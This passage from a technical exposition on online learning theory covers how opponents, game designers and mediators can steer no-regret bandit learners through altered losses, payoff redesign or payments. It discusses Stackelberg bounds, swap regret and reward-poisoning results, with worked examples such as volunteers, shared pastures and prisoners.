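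Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's choice. In the rounds where the learner plays Right, for example, the opponent's moves form some mix of Up and Down. If another arm were clearly better against this mix, the learner would have high swap regret, so this can happen only in groups with a vanishing share of the rounds. In every other group, the learner's arm is a best response to the opponent's mix. The opponent could have committed to that mix from the start, so it earns no more there than the Stackelberg value.

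Blum and Mansour found a general way to build such learners. It runs K copies of a no-regret algorithm, one for each arm.

1. Each copy proposes a set of selection probabilities.
2. The learner computes probabilities p with a special property: if it picks copy a with probability p(a) and then draws an arm from that copy's proposal, it ends up with each arm a with probability p(a) again.
3. The learner draws an arm from p.
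4. Copy a receives every arm's loss multiplied by p(a).

Copy a is thus responsible for the share of each round in which the learner chooses arm a. Its regret bound limits how much the learner could have gained by replacing a with any other arm, and the swap regret is at most the sum of the K bounds. A bandit learner doesn't see every arm's loss, but it can estimate the losses as EXP3 does.

With only two arms, an ordinary no-regret algorithm is also a no-swap-regret algorithm. A swap rule can replace every choice with the kettle, replace every choice with the toaster, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so if ordinary regret is at most 1,665, swap regret is at most 3,330. This is why the game above needs three arms.

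The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner loses very little by choosing wrongly, but the opponent gains 1 point. If the learner loses 0.001 per round, it could choose wrongly in every one of a million rounds with a swap regret of only 1,000, which is within EXP3's guarantee. The opponent would then gain a million points.

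Some games require a stronger condition than low swap regret. When a player has private information, such as how much a buyer values an item, researchers use a finer measure called polytope swap regret (*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, 2026).

Low swap regret may also fail to protect a group of learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match the opponent's move, while the opponent earns a point whenever the learners' choices differ. Each learner uses Blum and Mansour's method and has low swap regret, but the paper proves that the opponent can still manipulate them jointly.

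### Steering without exploitation

An opponent can still influence the learner even when its profit is limited. Hartline notes that an opponent can lead any no-regret algorithm to the Stackelberg outcome by playing the same mix of moves throughout. The learner gradually finds the best response to that mix. If that response is what the opponent wanted, low swap regret doesn't require the learner to choose anything else.

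*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong this influence can be in a market with two sellers. One seller sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price each round from a fixed distribution, without responding to its competitor. Competition would normally push prices down towards the cost of production, but a suitable distribution leads to prices within a constant factor of the monopoly price, even if the first seller's algorithm has low swap regret. Both sellers profit and the buyers pay more.

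An attacker who alters losses is in an even stronger position, because it can decide which arm is the learner's best choice. Suppose the attacker gets 1 point for every round on the target arm, minus the change it makes to the loss. Where the simpler of Ma and Zhou's attacks works, the target is the learner's best choice, and the attacker changes nothing when the learner chooses it. The attacker's Stackelberg value is therefore 1 point per round, which is the highest payoff possible, so limiting its average payoff to that value doesn't restrict it.

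### Altered losses under the stricter definitions

Ma and Zhou's theorems lead to the same conclusion without reference to games. Ma and Zhou do not state their results in terms of policy or swap regret, so what follows is an inference from their theorems and the two definitions.

Both attack rules take the reported losses from a template, a table that doesn't depend on the learner's choices. A learner who always chose the toaster would receive the losses in the toaster's column. Policy regret on the altered losses therefore equals ordinary observed regret. A guarantee of low policy regret against opponents with bounded memory covers these attacks, because their memory is zero.

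Swap regret on the altered losses also equals ordinary observed regret. In the template, the target has the lowest loss in every round, so the best swap rule replaces every arm with the target, which is the same comparison used in ordinary regret. The attack theorems therefore apply directly, and a bound on policy or swap regret limits how often the learner can choose other arms, just as a bound on ordinary regret does.

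Combining policy regret with swap regret doesn't help either. Arora and colleagues define a policy version of swap regret, which replaces the learner's entire sequence of choices according to a swap rule, and show that batches can keep it low against an opponent with bounded memory. But on a template, it again equals ordinary observed regret.

Ma and Zhou's simulation supports the inference for swap regret. It had only two arms, which makes EXP3 a no-swap-regret algorithm, and the attacker still got EXP3 to choose the target in nearly every round.

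The inference has several conditions:

- **What the learner sees.** The learner must receive only the altered loss of the arm it draws. Blum and Mansour's original method uses the losses of all arms. If a learner could see the true losses of the arms it didn't draw, changing one loss per round would no longer be enough to reproduce the template.
- **The regret rate.** Ma and Zhou's theorems cover regret rates from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. The batched version of EXP3 has a rate of 2/3, so it qualifies.
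- **The environment.** The true losses must be oblivious, because otherwise the template isn't a fixed table. Policy regret can then be low while ordinary regret is high, as in the example from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, and the attack theorems no longer follow from a bound on policy regret alone. A bound on swap regret that holds against adaptive opponents still implies the bound on ordinary regret that the attack needs.

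Batches make the learner somewhat harder to steer, but only because it learns more slowly. Suppose the toaster's loss is always 0.5 and the attacker reports 1 for the kettle. With batches of 71 rounds, EXP3's regret bound on the altered losses is about 14,100 over a million rounds. Under that bound, the shop could show the kettle up to 28,200 times, or in 2.8% of rounds, compared with 0.3% for ordinary EXP3. The attacker may have to change more losses, but the kettle's share of rounds still goes to zero as the horizon grows.

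## Steering several learners in a repeated game

The opponents in the previous section played the game themselves. An outsider can also steer the players by changing their payoffs, which Ma and colleagues call game redesign. They point out that the same mathematics applies whether the outsider wants to help the players or exploit them.

### Redesigning a game

Suppose three neighbours repeatedly decide whether to volunteer for a job that benefits them all. A volunteer has a loss of 0. Someone who doesn't volunteer has a loss of −1 if anyone else does, and 10 if nobody does. In each round the neighbours choose at the same time, and each sees only their own loss and uses it to update a no-regret algorithm. If the other two volunteer, the third can lower their loss from 0 to −1 by not volunteering. Universal volunteering is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can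 gain by changing only their own choice.

A designer who knows the game wants all three players to volunteer. Before each round, the designer can change the losses for every combination of choices, but the cost counts only changes to the losses that the players then receive. If it counted every changed entry, as the corruption measure C′ does, a fixed redesign would add the same amount to the total in every round.

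Ma and colleagues' "interior design" leaves the losses at the target outcome unchanged and makes each player's target action strictly dominant, meaning better than any alternative whatever the others do. Let n be the number of players, k the number who choose their target action, and ℓ* a player's original loss at the target outcome. The player's new loss is

ℓ* − (1 − k/n)ρ after the target action, and ℓ* + (k/n)ρ after any other action.

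A player who switches to the target action raises k by one and so reduces their own loss by exactly (1 − 1/n)ρ. The design requires every ℓ* to be at least ρ from both ends of the allowed range. With ρ = 1, the neighbours' losses change as follows.

| Others who volunteer | Volunteering: original | Redesigned | Not volunteering: original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
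| 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2/3 | 10 | 10 |

The formula would reduce the 10 in the last row to 0, but Ma and colleagues keep any original loss that already favours the target action more than the formula's value would.

Each time a neighbour stays at home instead of volunteering, their observed regret grows by at least 2/3. If each neighbour's regret is at most R, each stays at home at most 1.5R times, so there are at most 4.5R rounds in which any of them stays at home. The cost is zero in all other rounds, so the number of failures and the total cost are both of order T^α, as in the simpler attack on a single learner.

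Each player's losses depend on the other players, who respond to earlier rounds, so the regret bound must hold against adaptive adversaries. Ma and colleagues therefore use EXP3.P, whose bound does. For losses between −1 and 10, the bound limits each neighbour's regret to about 270,000 over ten million rounds. This guarantees that all three volunteer in at least 88% of rounds, and in simulation they did so in 98%. A round with one free-rider adds 7/3 to the designer's cost, so the 2% of rounds in which not all three volunteered account for nearly all of the simulated cost of 0.05 per round.

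### The same design for good and bad ends

In another example, two farmers share a pasture and can each graze up to 15 sheep. The price of a sheep is √(30 − s), where s is the total number of sheep. In equilibrium each farmer grazes 12 and earns about 29.4. If both grazed 10, each would earn about 31.6, but either could get 34.4 by grazing 13 while the other stayed at 10. A designer who wants to protect the farmers' income makes grazing 10 sheep each farmer's dominant choice.

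Ma and colleagues also consider a mafia boss who wants two arrested associates to stay silent. Each has a loss of 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both talk. If only one talks, the talker's loss is 1 and the silent prisoner's is 5. The boss raises the talker's loss to 2.5 and lowers the silent prisoner's to 1.5, so silence is always better. The prisoners benefit, and any harm falls on people outside the game.

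The formula is the same whether the designer changes real outcomes or only falsifies the reports of them. A tax on extra sheep changes what the farmers earn, so keeping their observed regret low benefits them. If the designer only falsifies the sales records, the farmers make the same choices, but their true regret may be high.

The table gives average results from five simulations of each game. The costs are not comparable between games because the losses have different ranges.

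| Game and target outcome | Target share, 10,000 rounds | Target share, 10 million | Cost per round, 10,000 | Cost per round, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three volunteers | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Ten sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Two silent prisoners | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rock against Paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

### When the target has the worst possible loss

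The last game in the table is rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of −1 for a win, 0 for a tie and 1 for a defeat. The designer wants the first player to choose Rock and the second to choose Paper, so the first player would always lose. The interior design can't produce this outcome, because the first player's loss is already at the maximum.

The "boundary design" mixes two games. In the first, the designer replaces the target losses with values away from the limits, here 0 for both players, and applies the interior design. In the second, every combination of choices gives the original target losses, 1 and −1. In round t, the first game has weight t^(α+ε−1) and the second has the remaining weight. The target actions are dominant in every round, but by a margin that shrinks with the first game's weight. Ma and Zhou's capped rule is a later version of this idea for a single learner.

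With ε = 0.3, the weight is about 0.25 in round 1,000. If the first player chooses Rock and the second chooses Paper, the designer then reports losses of 0.75 and −0.75. If the first player switched to Paper, their reported loss would be 0.87. By round ten million, the reported losses for Rock and Paper are 0.96 and −0.96, and switching to Paper would raise the first player's loss by only 0.02. If the original losses are the real ones, the first player loses every such round, even though Scissors would beat the second player's Paper.

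The proof follows the same steps as for one learner and gives the same lowest cost, of order T^(3/4) for EXP3.P at ε = 1/4. In the simulation with ε = 0.3, the cost was 0.40 per round, and changes to the target losses can account for at most 0.1 of that. At least three quarters of the cost therefore came from the 12% of rounds in which at least one learner chose another action. A value of ε above 1/4 makes such rounds rarer, which helps explain why it had a lower cost over these horizons.

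### Steering with payments only

A public body or a company may be able to reward players but not penalise them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator who watches the game and can only add non-negative payments. The mediator wants the players to reach a chosen equilibrium while the average payment goes to zero.

A mediator with a fixed total budget cannot always steer no-regret players. Suppose two players do better if both choose B than if both choose A, but neither gains by leaving A alone. To make switching worthwhile, the mediator must offer more than half a point. The players could stay on A whenever neither would gain by switching, and otherwise choose actions that collect more than half a point from the mediator. A budget of 100 points would run out in fewer than 200 such rounds. The proof lets the players choose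 any equilibrium for the first 10,000 rounds, which keeps their later regret within 2√T. Over a million rounds, they still choose A about 99% of the time. This shows only that some no-regret players can resist steering, but the mediator doesn't know whether it faces such players.

A budget that grows more slowly than T is enough when players move simultaneously, once per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays each player a small bonus b for choosing their target action, plus 1 if another player deviates from theirs in that round.

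Because the target is an equilibrium, a player can't gain by departing from it when everyone else follows it, and would also lose the bonus. If someone else departs, the extra payment of 1 outweighs anything the player could gain from another action. Every departure therefore adds at least b to the departing player's regret.

With two players, the mediator pays each player at most bT in bonuses, plus 1 for each departure by the other. If each player's regret is at most R, each departs at most R/b times, so the mediator pays each player at most bT + R/b in total. This bound is smallest at b = √(R/T), where it is 2√(RT). For regret of order √T, the total payment is of order T^(3/4), and the average payment per round falls as T^(−1/4).

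For example, EXP3 with two actions has a regret bound of about 3,400 over a million rounds when payoffs, including payments, range from 0 to just above 2. The best bonus is about 0.06. Each player receives at most about 117,000 in total, or 0.12 per round, and the players reach the target outcome in at least 88% of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the bound on the average payment per round falls to 0.037.

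The exponent 3/4 matches that of the capped attack on EXP3 because a smaller bonus, like a smaller gap, allows more departures. If each player would lose at least a fixed amount Δ by being the only one to leave the target, the mediator could drop the bonus and pay a player 1 + Δ only when someone else departs. By the same calculation, the total payment would then be of order √T.

Payments alone can't steer players to every equilibrium. Some equilibria require players to choose at random, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a game in which no sublinear payments can guarantee such an equilibrium. The mediator can solve this problem by drawing the actions at random itself, privately recommending to each player the action drawn for them, and paying the players to follow.

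### When the mediator sees only the path of play

Steering is harder in extensive-form games, where players may move in turn and may not see all earlier moves. If the mediator sees only the moves that occur, it can't reward a player for what they would have done at points the game didn't reach.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues show the difficulty with a version of the stag hunt for n players. In each round, either one player hunts alone or the whole group hunts, and all n + 1 possibilities are equally likely. A lone hunter earns half a point for Hare and nothing for Stag. In a group, the players choose one after another from a random starting point, without knowing whether they are hunting alone. If all choose Stag, everyone earns 1 point, but as soon as one chooses Hare, the round ends and no one earns anything.

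Everyone choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing Hare. To move players from Hare to Stag, the mediator could reward lone hunters for choosing Stag, but it would have to keep paying them after everyone had switched, because lone hunts would still occur. It could instead reward a player who starts a group hunt with Stag when the next player chooses Hare. This payment would stop once everyone had switched, but each player starts a group hunt only 1/n as often as they hunt alone, so the reward would have to exceed n/2, or 50 points in a game with 100 players. No constant limit on individual payments is high enough for all games of this kind.

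The mediator can still succeed if it can offer larger payments over longer horizons. It pays everyone a small bonus when all have followed the target, and otherwise pays a large amount to each player who has not deviated from it. With regret of order √T, the large payment grows as T^(1/8) and the average payment falls as T^(−1/8), so the total is of order T^(7/8). Halving the bound on the average payment therefore takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when players move only once. These worst-case rates may not be typical, since payments of at most 8 were enough in most of the games that Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested.

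Their method for these games needs a target computed in advance. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes this requirement and lets the mediator start without knowing the players' payoffs. The mediator uses some rounds to test how players respond to different payments, and the rest to steer them towards the best equilibrium it has found so far. Average payments again fall as T^(−1/8), apart from logarithmic factors. The players must have low regret separately for each signal the mediator sends, which a player could achieve by running a separate copy of EXP3 for each signal.

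### What each method can reach

The table compares the methods for players whose regret is of order √T.

| Method | Possible targets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign, target losses away from the limits | Any combination of actions | √T |
| Redesign, target losses at a limit | Any combination of actions | T^(3/4) |
| Payments, one simultaneous move | An existing equilibrium | T^(3/4) |
| Payments, only the path of play seen | An existing equilibrium | T^(7/8) |

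Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, note that payments can produce an outcome that isn't an equilibrium only at a cost of order T. If the two prisoners stay silent in nearly every round, each could reduce their loss by 1 per round by talking. A no-regret prisoner won't keep passing up that gain, so the boss must pay each of them about 1 per round, or 20 million in total over ten million rounds. Redesign cost only about 300,000 in the simulation because it works mainly by threatening a prisoner who talks with a higher loss, and the threat costs nothing in rounds when nobody talks.

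Lasting payments may still be worthwhile if the boss values silence at more than 2 per round. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the highest average value, after payments, that a payer can guarantee against no-regret players. A payer who does not initially know the players' payoffs can come within order T^(−1/4) of that value. To learn one player's payoffs, the payer gradually lowers the payment for actions the player chooses often and raises it for the others. If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the player, the average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, which reveals the 0.4 difference in payoffs.

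Redesign also has limits when actions affect the situation the players face next. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study attacks that only change rewards, keep them within their original range, and follow a rule based on the current situation. They show that for some targets, no such attack can succeed while keeping the total change to rewards sublinear in T. They argue that changing the rewards for target actions would make this total grow in proportion to T. That is true of a fixed change but not of one that shrinks over time, so the result doesn't rule out a version of the boundary design.

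Their own attack on rewards works only if the target's average loss is far enough below 1 that a penalty now outweighs any later benefit. If average losses span the whole range from 0 to 1, this condition cannot hold in any game with more than one step. An attacker who can also replace the players' actions avoids the problem by substituting the target action whenever a player departs from it and reporting a loss of 1.

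An attacker may not need access to every player's data. Yao and colleagues study games with continuous choices and a single equilibrium, such as firms deciding how much to produce. Their attacker changes only one firm's observed profits, so that the firm's best choice appears lower than it is by a fixed amount. The observed profit equals the true profit at this new choice, so the changes shrink as the firms settle.

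Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns about 0.11. If the attacker makes the first firm produce 0.1 less than its best response, that firm settles at an output of 0.2 and its rival at 0.4. The first firm's profit falls to 0.08 and its rival's rises to 0.16, although the attacker does not tamper with the rival's data. The price rises from about 0.33 to 0.40.

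Yao and colleagues' upper bound on the total change the attacker must make is of order T^(8/9) for one learning algorithm and T^(5/6) for another that converges faster. Faster learning also lowers the upper bound for a single bandit learner.
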